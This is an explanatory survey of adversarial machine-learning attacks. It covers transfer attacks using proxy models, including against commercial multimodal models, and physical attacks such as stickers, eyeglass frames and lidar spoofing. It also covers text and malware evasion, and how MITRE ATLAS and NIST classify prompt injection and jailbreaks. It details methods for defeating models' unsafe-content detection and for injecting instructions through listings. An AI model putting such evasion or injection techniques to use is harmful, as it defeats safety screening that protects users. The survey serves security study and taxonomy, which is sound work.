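Their target was a classifier of handwritten digits that MetaMind, an online service, had trained automatically on data they uploaded. They did not know its architecture. After six rounds of training, their proxy labelled 81.2 percent of test digits correctly, against about 95 percent for the target. The target nevertheless misclassified 84.24 percent of the images they crafted on the proxy with FGSM at $\varepsilon = 0.3$. They trained a second proxy starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, using about 6,400 queries. Its accuracy was 67 percent, but the target misclassified 78.72 percent of the images crafted on it.

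For traffic signs, the researchers trained the target model themselves, and it misclassified 64 to 69 percent of the crafted images. The least accurate of the three proxies did about as well as the others, or better. A proxy only needs decision boundaries similar to the target's, so an attacker cannot choose one by its accuracy alone.

The proxy's architecture seems to matter more than Papernot and colleagues concluded when they called its effect limited. In their comparison of nine architectures, transfer rates ranged from 43 to 76 percent, and the best proxy had the same architecture as the target.

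Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, tested whether errors also carry over between different kinds of model. They trained neural networks, support vector machines, decision trees, nearest-neighbour models and logistic regression models to recognise digits. More than 94 percent of the crafted images transferred between logistic regression models trained on separate data, and at least 49 percent transferred between neural networks. Images crafted on a logistic regression model also fooled a decision tree 87.42 percent of the time. The neural network was the hardest to fool in the comparison across kinds of model, misclassifying between 0.82 and 38.27 percent of the crafted images, depending on the model that produced them.

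The researchers then attacked digit classifiers they had trained through Amazon's and Google's services. Using a logistic regression proxy trained with 800 queries, they made Amazon's model misclassify 96.19 percent of crafted images and Google's 88.94 percent. They later worked out that Amazon's service used logistic regression, the kind of model for which transfer had worked best. These high rates also come from tiny greyscale digits with plainly visible perturbations, so they are a poor guide to attacks on photographs. Other researchers have used the approach beyond images, evading Proofpoint's email protection after training a copy of the model behind it.

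### Why mistakes carry over

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, analysed transfer by treating the target's loss as approximately linear around the input. Suppose the attacker can change an image by at most $\varepsilon$ in $\ell_2$ distance. Someone who knew the target's gradient $g$ would move along it and raise the loss by about $\varepsilon\|g\|$. The attacker has only the proxy's gradient $\hat g$, and moving along that raises the target's loss by about

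$$\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g\|\cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. For example, if the target's gradient has length 2 and the budget is 0.5, an attacker with full access can raise the loss by about 1. With a proxy for which $\cos\theta$ is 0.3, the rise is only 0.3, which may not be enough to change the label.

Transfer depends on how sensitive the target is to changes in its input and how well the proxy's gradient lines up with the target's. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change leaves no margin if the target's decision boundary is slightly further away than the proxy's. Carlini and Wagner's constant $\kappa$ adds a margin by pushing the image well past the proxy's boundary.

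The proxy's complexity also matters. A complex model can have an irregular loss surface with peaks that depend on its training data. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may produce an image that fails even against the same kind of model trained on different data. Simpler models have smoother loss surfaces, so they usually make better proxies. Demontis and colleagues found support for all three factors in experiments on handwritten digits, faces and Android malware, using linear models, random forests and neural networks. Their simulated attacker could not query the target.

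This analysis does not explain why the gradients of two separately trained models should line up. A likely reason is that the models learn from similar data. If networks rely on faint but useful patterns in photographs, as the 2019 work on non-robust features suggests, two networks with different architectures can pick up the same patterns. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) presents this as a possible explanation but describes the reasons for transfer as unknown.

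The survey also cites 2017 experiments on large image models. Liu and colleagues easily found untargeted examples that transferred, but targeted ones rarely kept their target label on the new model. This is consistent with the geometry, since many directions lead out of the "tortoise" region and far fewer lead into the "cat" region. The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks disappears for a malware detector with only two labels, because each input has only one wrong label.

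### Transfer between image classifiers

Published transfer rates are hard to compare because researchers use different proxies, targets and budgets. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them in a common framework. Some of the attacks failed to beat older baselines, which suggests that the original comparisons were unfair.

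In their standard test, they crafted 1,000 images on a convolutional proxy, ResNet-50, with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 16/255, or 16 brightness steps, and counted any wrong label as a success. The table shows the success rates of three attacks. GRA is a later method designed for transfer, and ViT is a vision transformer, whose architecture is very different from the proxy's.

| Attack | ResNet-50 (proxy) | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT |
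|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 49.2% | 54.6% | 32.8% | 11.9% |
| FGSM, ten small steps | 99.6% | 36.5% | 17.7% | 7.5% |
| GRA | 97.5% | 84.6% | 81.9% | 46.3% |

The ten-step attack fooled the proxy almost every time but did worse than a single crude step on every other network in the table, presumably because it exploited details that only the proxy had. An attacker can therefore infer very little about success on the target from success on the proxy. Even GRA fooled the vision transformer less than half the time.

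### Transfer to commercial multimodal models

A company could also screen its listings with a multimodal model, such as a vision-language model. Researchers who attack commercial models of this kind often use proxies from CLIP, a family of open models that match images with captions.

*ADVEDM* (2025) tested two attacks on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.5, using 100 photographs and four proxy models. Success rates were about 20 percent lower for one attack and 30 percent lower for the other than when attackers had partial knowledge of the target.

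Later results are much stronger. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make models describe a different picture chosen in advance. They used three CLIP proxies, a budget of 16/255 and no queries to the targets during crafting. Their attack succeeded 77.1 percent of the time on average across ten commercial models, with rates of 77.2 percent for GPT-5.4, 81.6 percent for Claude 4.6 and 80.9 percent for Gemini 3.1. Crafting one image took about four minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

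The success rate depended heavily on the budget and the number of proxies. On six of the commercial models, it averaged 81.4 percent with the full budget and three proxies. Halving the budget lowered it to 47.7 percent, and using only one proxy lowered it to 60 percent. Adding a fourth proxy raised it only to 82.2 percent.

Older attacks did poorly against the ten commercial models. AnyAttack and COA had average success rates of 2.1 and 0.6 percent. M-Attack was published with "over 90% success rate" against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1 in its title, but Nie and colleagues measured 29.1 percent against GPT-5.4. The newer model may be harder to fool, or the difference may come partly from the test conditions. Some goals have also proved harder than getting a model to misdescribe an image. Nie and colleagues cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues, who failed to find transferable image jailbreaks,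 which are images that get a model to produce content it would normally refuse.

Most of these rates depend on another language model's judgement. Nie and colleagues had each target describe the crafted image and the picture it was supposed to imitate, then asked a language model to rate the descriptions' similarity from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.5 as a success. This test is looser than requiring an exact label, so the results do not directly contradict the 2017 finding that targeted examples rarely transfer.

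Such judges can be unreliable. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels on 6,442 samples and found that the judges considerably overstated the success of attacks, with accuracy close to chance in some conditions. But that study was about harmful text, and comparing two descriptions is probably easier. The near-zero scores of AnyAttack and COA also suggest that Nie and colleagues' judge rarely mistook unrelated descriptions for matches. The threshold raises a more serious doubt, because a description can score just above 0.5 and still miss much of the intended picture.

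Another of their experiments avoids this problem and is closer to the marketplace's situation. They asked models whether images with known labels contained a particular kind of unsafe content, such as violence. The attack reduced GPT-5.5's average detection rate from 76.3 to 9.1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7 to 1.0 percent. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. In the description test, the attack fooled GPT-5.5 in 64 percent of cases without reasoning and 70 percent with high reasoning effort.

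### Choosing between queries and transfer

| | Black-Box Optimization | Black-Box Transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Repeated queries to the target, preferably with scores | A proxy model, plus a way to deliver the finished input |
| Main cost | Queries for every new image | Obtaining the proxy, then computing time for each image |
| Reliability | High in tests with enough queries, and the attacker sees when the image works | Varies greatly with the proxy, target and method, and the attacker cannot be sure without a check |
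| Traces with the operator | Often thousands of similar images | None before delivery if the proxy is public, or a log of training queries if it is not |

An attacker with many images has a strong reason to prefer a proxy. Using NES on 100 photographs at the median query count above would take more than a million queries. A proxy trained on the target's answers requires only one set of queries for all the images. Papernot and colleagues' second proxy took about 6,400, although classifying handwritten digits is much easier than classifying photographs.

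A log of NES or HopSkipJump queries would show the same picture many times with different noise, a pattern that a defender monitoring queries could look for. Queries for training a proxy are more varied, at least at first, but the training method of Papernot and colleagues adds slightly shifted copies of earlier queries in every round. They also warned that a large number of queries would make an attacker easy to detect.

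Some attackers combine the two methods. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) describes crafting an image on 20 proxies and using the target's answers to adjust how much weight each proxy gets. Against Google Cloud Vision, this changed the top label for 91 of 100 images, with an average of 2.9 queries per image. The researchers counted any new top label as a success, so a change from "tortoise" to "reptile" would have counted even if it didn't help the seller. Still, an operator would have trouble telling three queries from ordinary use.

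Queries may add little if the proxies are already good. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, tested two versions of an attack on GPT-5, Gemini-3.5-Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both versions computed the perturbation on proxies, but one also queried the target model to find which parts of the image most affected its answers. That version succeeded up to 97 percent of the time, and the version without queries up to 93 percent. Both figures are best cases, so the typical benefit of querying could be larger or smaller than four points.

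## Physical objects, text and software as crafted inputs

So far the marketplace seller has crafted an image file and uploaded it almost unchanged. Suppose sellers must now photograph each animal live in the marketplace's app. The seller can still put a sticker on the tortoise's shell, but a camera produces the image that reaches the classifier. In ATLAS, this is Physical Environment Access. Spammers and malware authors have a related problem. They control the file they send, but spam has to make sense to a reader and malware has to run.

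### How a camera undoes a perturbation

In *Accessorize to a Crime*, Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016) measured how much printing alone distorts a perturbation. In digital tests where the attacker could alter any pixel of a face, a face-recognition network made the intended mistake every time, with an average change of 1.7 brightness steps per pixel. When the researchers printed and scanned a perturbation, the average error was 22.9 steps, about 13 times the change the digital attack needed.

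An error's effect depends on its pattern as well as its size, because random errors mostly cancel out. In the earlier example of a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, the score fell by 0.5 because the seller matched the direction of each change to the sign of its weight. If the camera shifts the picture sideways by one pixel, each change is multiplied by its neighbour's weight instead. If neighbouring weights have unrelated signs, the changes act like random noise and typically move the score by only 0.016, so the label stays "tortoise". Blur weakens the attack similarly, by averaging neighbouring changes that have opposite signs. Image networks tolerate small shifts better than this classifier, but the problem remains.

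### Expectation over transformation

Researchers had already shown in 2016 that some FGSM images still worked after someone printed them and photographed the page almost straight on. Such images usually failed once the viewpoint or lighting varied. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, therefore built this variation into the search. Their method, expectation over transformation, solves

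$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim T}\Big[\log P\big(t \mid \tau(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(\tau(x'), \tau(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\tau$ is a transformation the input might undergo in the world, such as a rotation or dimmer light, drawn at random from a distribution $T$ that the attacker chooses. $P$ is the probability the network gives to the attacker's label $t$, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the search penalises visible changes. $d$ is the distance between the original and crafted versions after the transformation, as the camera would see them.

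Suppose one pattern makes the network give "rifle" a probability of 0.98 from the front but only 0.05 from either side, while another pattern gives 0.60 from all three directions. An attack optimized only for the front view would select the first pattern. Expectation over transformation uses the average log probability over the three views, which is about −2.0 for the first pattern and −0.5 for the second. It therefore selects the second pattern, which produces the wrong label from all three directions.

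The method can't average over every possible view, so it samples a batch of random views at each step and follows their average gradient. For a solid object, $x$ is the colour pattern on its surface, and $\tau$ includes rendering the object from some angle. Each pixel in the rendering is a weighted sum of pixels in the pattern plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to the pattern is easy to compute.

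The researchers had full access to their target, the Inception v3 network. It gave 1,000 flat images the attacker's label in an average of 96.4 percent of random views. The average for 200 simulated solid objects was 83.4 percent, with large differences between objects. The researchers then 3D-printed two of their designs and photographed each 100 times from many angles. The network labelled a toy turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave another wrong label in 16 and recognised the turtle in two. It labelled a baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and recognised it in ten. It had recognised the unaltered prints every time.

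Two objects are too few to estimate how often the method works on printed objects in general. The method also offers no guarantee for conditions outside $T$, and covering a wider range of conditions usually requires a larger, more visible change. The printer's colours were noticeably wrong, but the researchers did not need a precise model of the printer because they treated colour error as another random transformation.

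### Eyeglass frames

Sharif and colleagues had taken a different approach to a physical attack, confining the perturbation to the front of a pair of eyeglass frames, which covered about 6.5 percent of the image. They looked for a pattern that worked across a set of photographs of the wearer, and favoured smooth patterns because cameras do not capture sharp differences between neighbouring pixels well. They measured which colours their printer could reproduce and penalised the rest. Printing one pair cost about 22 cents.

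Three of the researchers wore the frames in front of a camera. They attacked two networks they had trained themselves, one to recognise ten people and the other 143. In the table, "dodging" means the network failed to recognise the wearer, and "impersonation" means it identified the wearer as a specific other person. The last column counts an impersonation only if the network's confidence exceeded a threshold, as an operator might require.

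| Network | Wearer | Dodging | Impersonation | Impersonation with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 people | A | 100% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| 10 people | B | 97.2% | 88.0% | 75.0% |
| 10 people | C | 80.0% | 16.1% | 0% |
| 143 people | A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 143 people | B | 100% | 16.2% | 0% |
| 143 people | C | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In digital tests with the same frame design, every impersonation had succeeded against both networks. The comparison is rough because the people and targets differed, but the digital results did not indicate that two of the six physical impersonations would mostly fail. Success in one of six attempts might still be enough at a door that allows unlimited tries, but with the threshold, those two wearers never succeeded.

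Wearer C never fooled the smaller network with frames of the normal size, and he needed a pair that covered 10 percent of the image. He was the only person in the network's training photographs who wore glasses, so the researchers suspect that it had learned to associate glasses with him.

The conditions were easy for the attackers. They knew everything about the networks, stood at a fixed distance from the camera in a room without outside windows, and kept a neutral expression while changing their pose only slightly. Sharif and colleagues consider this setup realistic for an entrance inside a building but not for a street camera.

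### Road signs

A road sign's distance and angle from a moving car change constantly. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) crafted stop signs using both photographs taken under varied conditions and simulated changes, because they thought simulation alone might miss some physical effects. They limited the perturbation to the sign, since an attacker cannot control the background, and shaped some stickers to resemble graffiti.

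The researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed signs with a smartphone from a car travelling at up to 20 miles per hour on a straight road, and classified every tenth frame. They attacked two classifiers they had built and fully understood, one for American signs and one mainly for German signs. The table shows how often each classifier returned the speed limit they wanted.

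| Crafted stop sign | Classifier | Fixed positions | Moving car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Printed poster with subtle changes | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | American | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Black and white abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Black and white abstract stickers | German | 80% | 87.5% |

These percentages come from small samples, and the 80 percent is 12 photographs out of 15. The graffiti-like stickers worked from every position at least 15 feet away, and all five failures were at 5 or 10 feet. An average success rate is therefore a poor guide to when the attack would work during a car's approach.

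Some later descriptions go well beyond this evidence. The 2019 review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* says the stickers can confuse an autonomous vehicle "from any distance and viewpoint", but the experiment did not involve an autonomous vehicle.

### From a classifier to a working vehicle

A road-sign classifier receives a picture already cropped to the sign, whereas a detector must first find the sign in the whole scene. Eykholt and colleagues cropped the images by hand. When they used partly random crops instead, the abstract stickers produced the intended label in 70 percent of cases on the American classifier and 60 percent on the German one. The classifiers still mislabeled most of the other images.

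*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) states the resulting objection in its title, but Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) describes several such exchanges, in which one group found that physical attacks failed under realistic conditions and another then produced a stronger attack. It proposes putting a dotted sticker on the camera, which leaves the object unchanged but requires access to the camera.

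Fooling a detector may not change what a car does. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests of published attacks on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some attacks worked reliably against certain functions, but not against commercial systems in general, and overall success rates were much lower than expected. The attackers had designed the perturbations on other models, so poor transfer may explain some of the failures.

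Another likely reason is that commercial systems store the signs they recognise. Suppose stickers hide a sign in 90 percent of frames, and the car processes 20 frames as it approaches. If the errors were independent, the sign would stay hidden in all 20 only about 12 percent of the time. Otherwise, the car would recognise the sign at least once and could store it. Eykholt and colleagues had expected cars to take a majority vote over the frames, and under that rule the same stickers would almost always succeed. A 90 percent success rate on single images can therefore mean near-certain success or probable failure, depending on software that the attacker may never have seen. Storing signs could also help an attacker who wants the car to register a sign that isn't there, because one false recognition might be enough.

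Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, cite earlier work in which attacks caused more than 70 percent misdetection but failed to affect a full driving system. They ran their tests on small research cars that followed a track at 1 to 2 metres per second. Their digital attacker was already inside the car's software and altered each frame before the network received it. The extra steps of PGD noticeably slowed the car's processing, while FGSM added little delay. Projecting false lane lines onto the road required no gradient, pulled the steering far off course and left processing speed almost unchanged. These cars had one camera and no defences, so they are a poor guide to commercial vehicles.

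Other recent tests target lidar, a sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses. In *SLAMSpoof* (2025), Nagata, Koide and colleagues fired false laser signals at sensors on ground vehicles and caused position errors of more than 4.2 metres, wider than a typical lane, with three popular positioning algorithms. *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026) reports nearly 100 percent success against three such algorithms in an indoor test. The researchers processed each recording 100 times with different random starting values, so the figure does not represent 100 separate physical attacks. Such positioning software can match laser scans geometrically without a neural network, so the false signals might not count as adversarial data under ATLAS.

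The success of a lidar attack also depends on how the rest of the car responds. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks, traces how a false signal leads to a collision. To hide an obstacle, the attacker has to keep the signal going, and the car has to trust lidar over its other sensors. The car must then plan a dangerous route because it doesn't detect the obstacle. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) reports road tests with mirrors that deceive lidar, but it covers only one family of sensors, in dry weather and at low speed.

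### Sound recordings

A sound file is a long list of numbers, so gradient methods apply to it much as they do to images. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text system, with full access to the model. They chose ten wrong phrases for each of 100 recordings, and the system transcribed every crafted recording as exactly the phrase they had chosen. On average, the perturbation was 31 decibels quieter than the original recording, so its peak was about 3 percent as high. They compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking.

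None of these recordings still worked after the researchers played them through a speaker and recorded them with a microphone. Slight random noise defeated the basic version. A recording could withstand such noise if the researchers made the perturbation about 10 decibels louder, and MP3 compression if they made it about 15 decibels louder. A later attack, CommanderSong, worked through the air, but *Weighted-Sampling Audio Adversarial Example Attack* (2019) points out that CommanderSong's developers had tested it only on music clips.

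### Text

An attacker can make a pixel one percent brighter, but no word lies one percent of the way from "tortoise" to "turtle". A language model turns words into lists of numbers, and the gradient with respect to those numbers can suggest a useful direction, but the point it leads to almost never corresponds to a real word. Attackers therefore search through separate options, changing characters, words or whole sentences, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* describes. If each word in a 20-word sentence has ten possible replacements, there are $11^{20}$ versions, or nearly 700 billion billion. That is too many to test, so the attacker changes a few words at a time and keeps the changes that help.

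The new text must also keep its meaning. Suppose the marketplace screens descriptions as well as photographs, and a seller writes, "I do not sell live animals." Changing one letter turns "not" into "now" and reverses the meaning, while a paraphrase could replace nearly every word and preserve it. The number of edits is therefore a poor perturbation budget for text, and researchers cannot assume, as they do for images, that a small change preserves the true label. They need people or another model to check whether the crafted sentence still means the same thing. Otherwise they may count a classifier as fooled when it has responded correctly to a change in meaning.

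A seller also needs buyers to understand the tortoise listing, so random letters would not work even though they might get past the filter. Prompts that steer language models are constrained differently, since the attacker may not need any person to understand them.

### Software and network traffic

Many malware detectors turn a program into a list of features, such as the permissions it requests, and then classify the list. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) calls the set of programs the problem space and the set of feature lists the feature space. A function $\varphi$ turns a program $z$ into its feature list $x = \varphi(z)$.

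Gradient methods work on a program's list of features, $x$. They may find a perturbation $\delta$ for which the detector would classify $x + \delta$ as harmless, but the attacker still needs a real program with those features. Many programs can have the same list, and some lists match no program, so there is usually no formula for converting a list back into a program. Researchers call this the inverse feature-mapping problem.

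For example, suppose a network traffic detector records the number of packets in a connection, the total bytes and the average packet size. A connection with 10 packets and 5,000 bytes has an average packet size of 500 bytes. If a gradient search lowers the average to 300 bytes without changing the other two values, the resulting values describe a connection that cannot exist.

According to Pierazzi and colleagues, researchers should state which changes the attacker can make and what the program must still do afterwards. They should also say whether the changes survive automatic clean-up, such as the removal of unused code, and whether the result would look normal to a human analyst. Checking that the program still does its job is hard because no general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically. Researchers therefore run the original and modified programs through a set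 of tests and compare the results.

Meeting these conditions often changes features that the attacker did not mean to touch. Pierazzi and colleagues call the extra changes side-effect features, $\eta$, so the finished program $z'$ has the list

$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta$$

Suppose a linear detector gives a program a score of 1.0 and flags anything above zero. The attacker finds a $\delta$ that would lower the score by 1.2, to −0.2, and so evade detection. But a working program with those features also needs other components, which raise the score by 0.3. The final score is 0.1, so the detector still flags the program. Such side effects can also lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance.

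Software attacks are possible despite these obstacles. Pierazzi and colleagues, who had full knowledge of a leading research detector, automatically produced thousands of Android apps that evaded it, taking a few minutes per app on average. Few researchers had attempted anything similar. Among more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning from the previous six years, Pierazzi and colleagues counted about 40 on malware, and many of those worked only in feature space.

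### What a digital check can establish

Pierazzi and colleagues also prove that an evasive program can exist only if a successful change to its feature list exists under the corresponding constraints. The reverse holds if the attacker can produce every permitted feature change in a real program. Someone who uploads an image comes close, because they can set each pixel separately. A malware author usually can't produce every permitted change, and neither can someone who puts stickers on a sign.

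This limits what an attacker learns from the Verify Attack step. If an accurate digital test shows that the classifier still labels the altered photograph "tortoise", the seller can discard the design without making a sticker. If the photograph does fool the classifier, the seller still doesn't know whether the colours will print properly, whether the sticker will work from other angles, or what the app does to the picture. The seller could learn more by photographing the actual sticker through the marketplace's app, but that may leave a record of each attempt. Similarly, someone testing a crafted road sign has to put it where cars and passers-by can see it, unless they have a private road and the same model of car.

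## How ATLAS and NIST classify crafted prompts and adversarial examples

Suppose the marketplace replaces its image classifier with a vision-language model that reads a listing's photograph and description and decides whether to publish it. The tortoise seller can still alter the photograph, but can also try to get the listing approved by adding text to the description that is meant for the model rather than buyers. MITRE and NIST treat these as different attacks, but both have trouble classifying an altered photograph that goes to this kind of model.

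### What a misleading prompt shares with an altered image

In both attacks, the seller chooses an input for its effect and does not change the model's parameters. Biggio and Roli's expression for the attacker's problem still applies if $\Phi$ is the set of descriptions the seller could submit. MITRE defines adversarial data as inputs modified to have the attacker's desired effect. This definition would also cover many prompts if MITRE did not label the technique Predictive AI.

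The search methods also apply to language models. A jailbreak gets a model to produce output that its provider meant to withhold. According to MITRE, some automated methods find jailbreaks by optimising a string of tokens directly, which produces text that makes no sense to a person. Attackers can do this with full access to a model's weights or with queries alone, the same division that ATLAS makes for images.

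Most prompts, however, work differently from image perturbations. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of language-model applications to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel. They compare this to SQL injection, in which a database runs an outsider's text as a command. An image classifier takes no instructions, so no photograph can give it a new task. A perturbation works by pushing an image across a nearby decision boundary, whereas a prompt can work because the model correctly interprets and follows its instructions. The nonsensical strings are an exception, since they resemble perturbations more than instructions.

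Distance is also harder to define for prompts. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on chatbots that refuse requests containing a forbidden term. The chatbot answered when the term was drawn as a picture made of text characters. Both prompts mean the same thing, so they put the semantic distance between them at "precisely zero", even though the prompts differ in many characters. A limit on changes in meaning would therefore allow this attack, while a small limit on changed characters would forbid it. Many prompts also have no original version to measure from.

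The formal definition of an adversarial example also requires a correct output $y$. A photograph of a tortoise has one correct label, but a request to summarise a listing has thousands of acceptable answers, so somebody has to judge whether the model's answer serves the attacker. With a jailbreak, the answer may even be accurate, and the provider objects only to the model giving it.

This last difference depends more on the task than on the model. If the marketplace's model can only answer "publish" or "reject", each listing again has one right answer, and the condition $f(x') \ne y$ applies equally well to a description and a photograph. Vassilev and colleagues note that people already use generative models for predictive tasks, such as deciding whether a text is positive or negative.

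A successful prompt can also have wider effects than an altered photograph, which makes a classifier misjudge only that photograph. MITRE warns that the effects of an injected prompt can last for a whole session. It also lists prompts that make a model copy them into its output, from which they can spread to other models.

### The ATLAS techniques for prompts

ATLAS divides the work on prompts among several techniques. The table covers the five that are most similar to crafting an image.

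| Technique | What the attacker does | Tactic |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Crafting (AML.T0065) | Writes a prompt to get past a generative system's defences | Resource Development |
| Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) | Writes content for a system to retrieve when users ask questions | Resource Development |
| LLM Prompt Obfuscation (AML.T0068) | Disguises a prompt so that people or filters overlook it | Defense Evasion |
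| LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) | Feeds the model a prompt that makes it act in unintended ways | Execution |
| LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) | Gets the model to override its safety restrictions | Defense Evasion, Privilege Escalation |

One attack can involve most of these techniques. The seller writes the text (AML.T0065), may hide it from buyers (AML.T0068), and puts it in a listing that the model reads (AML.T0051). If the model then ignores a safety restriction, the attack is also a jailbreak (AML.T0054).

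MITRE's choice of tactics is harder to justify. It describes prompt crafting as using knowledge of the target system to write a prompt, and often revising it until it works consistently. That closely matches AI Attack Staging, where attackers use their knowledge of a target to tailor an attack. Craft Adversarial Data belongs to that tactic, but MITRE put prompt crafting under Resource Development when it added the technique in March 2025. Perhaps it had reusable prompts in mind, since people publish jailbreaks that work on whole classes of models, but universal perturbations are reusable too. Because the two techniques sit under different tactics, a team that reviews only AI Attack Staging will find altered images but miss crafted prompts.

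Two other tactics, Execution and Defense Evasion, must be read broadly to cover crafted prompts. MITRE's description of Execution concerns malicious code. A prompt is not code in the usual sense, although it can lead an AI agent to run code. Defense Evasion concerns attackers who avoid detection by AI-based security software such as malware detectors. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot bypasses the chatbot's own restrictions and may not be trying to avoid detection.

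MITRE divides prompt injection by how the prompt reaches the model. In the Direct form, the attacker types it as a user of the model. In the Indirect form, the model picks it up from another source, such as a website or database, while doing its normal work. The Triggered form, which MITRE added in November 2025 for agents, activates on a user's action or an event in the victim's environment. The seller's description best fits the Indirect form, because the marketplace's model reads it as material to check and the seller never talks to the model.

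In the July 2026 release, MITRE gives its top maturity rating, Realized, to prompt crafting, prompt injection and jailbreaks. It rates Retrieval Content Crafting and the Indirect and Triggered forms of injection as Demonstrated. The top rating for prompt injection is therefore based on attacks in which the attackers typed the prompts themselves.

Retrieval Content Crafting does not have to include instructions. MITRE notes that the crafted content can stand alone or accompany a prompt injection. Suppose the marketplace's model looks up unfamiliar animals in online care guides, and the seller publishes a false guide that describes a tortoise species as a kind of frog. The model may report the guide's contents accurately and still approve the listing. The attack exploits trust in the source, and neither a better decision boundary nor a separate channel for instructions would prevent it.

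Jailbreaking is the least similar to crafting an image, because MITRE defines it by its result. An attacker who has a model's weights can retrain it or remove parts of it so that it no longer refuses requests, and this counts as a jailbreak even if every later prompt is ordinary. The technique therefore includes changes to both the model and the input, which ATLAS separates for predictive models.

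### An altered photograph and a model that reads text

The marketplace's new model takes both images and text, which tests ATLAS's division between predictive and generative AI.

If the seller perturbs the photograph so that the model describes the tortoise as a frog, and computes the perturbation on open proxy models, the method is Black-Box Transfer. MITRE labels this sub-technique only Predictive AI, although a model that answers in text is generative. A team that consults only the records labelled Generative AI will therefore miss the method, which Nie and colleagues used to fool commercial models most of the time. Indirect prompt injection includes prompts in "text or multimedia", but it doesn't cover this attack because the photograph contains no prompt.

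If the photograph shows a written instruction that the model follows, the attack is indirect prompt injection through an image. The seller has not computed a perturbation, and a person looking at the picture could also read the instruction.

The hardest case to classify is a perturbation that makes the model act as though it had read an instruction that isn't visible in the image. An analyst needs both labels here, because the attacker uses crafting to achieve injection. Recording only the crafting would leave out whether the attacker disrupted the model's answer or controlled it, two outcomes that *VisInject* scores separately.

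An image could also get a model to produce content that it should withhold. MITRE describes a jailbreak as the result of "adversarial prompting" or of changes to the model or its safety mechanisms, so using such an image counts as a jailbreak only if the image counts as a prompt.

These cases differ in how the input works, which ATLAS's platform labels don't show because they describe the target. MITRE could fix the first case by adding the label Generative AI to AML.T0043. The ATLAS record for access through an inference API already has the labels for predictive, generative and agentic AI. It also links to the crafting technique, so a reader who follows the link can still find it.

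### How NIST classifies attacks

NIST and MITRE started from common work, a 2019 draft by Tabassi, Burns and colleagues titled *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning*, which set out a shared vocabulary for the field. One of its five authors worked at NIST and the other four at MITRE. NIST later replaced the draft with its AI 100-2 series, whose 2025 edition is the taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues.

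ATLAS organises attacks by what attackers do. Vassilev and colleagues classify an attack by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. When the seller used queries to fool the original image classifier, the target was a predictive system at the deployment stage, and the goal was an integrity violation. The seller could query the model and control its input, but knew little about its internals.

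NIST also added an index to the 2025 edition so that readers could refer to individual attacks precisely. It lists evasion as NISTAML.022 and black-box evasion as NISTAML.025, both under integrity violations. In a June 2025 note on the edition (Vassilev et al.), NIST reported an unspecified error on the page where the index begins, but both codes also appear in the main text.

ATLAS counts sponge examples and inputs with backdoor triggers as adversarial data, but Vassilev and colleagues classify both outside evasion. They list sponge examples as energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014), under availability, and treat inputs with backdoor triggers as part of backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023). NIST's evasion category is therefore narrower than MITRE's crafting technique and closer to the research definition of an adversarial example.

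For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth attacker goal, misuse, which means getting around restrictions that the system's owner has placed on its use. Misuse covers answers that are accurate but forbidden, because it does not require the output to be wrong. A jailbreak is one kind of direct prompting attack and has no code of its own.

Whether an attack is direct or indirect depends on the attacker's capabilities. A direct attacker can query the model, while an indirect one can change the outside material that the model reads. The seller's description is outside material for the marketplace's model, so NIST and MITRE would both call the attack indirect.

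Some codes appear under more than one goal. In the generative index, prompt injection (NISTAML.018) appears under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse. Vassilev and colleagues explain that attackers can use the same technique for different purposes. A report that gives only the code NISTAML.018 therefore leaves out the attacker's goal.

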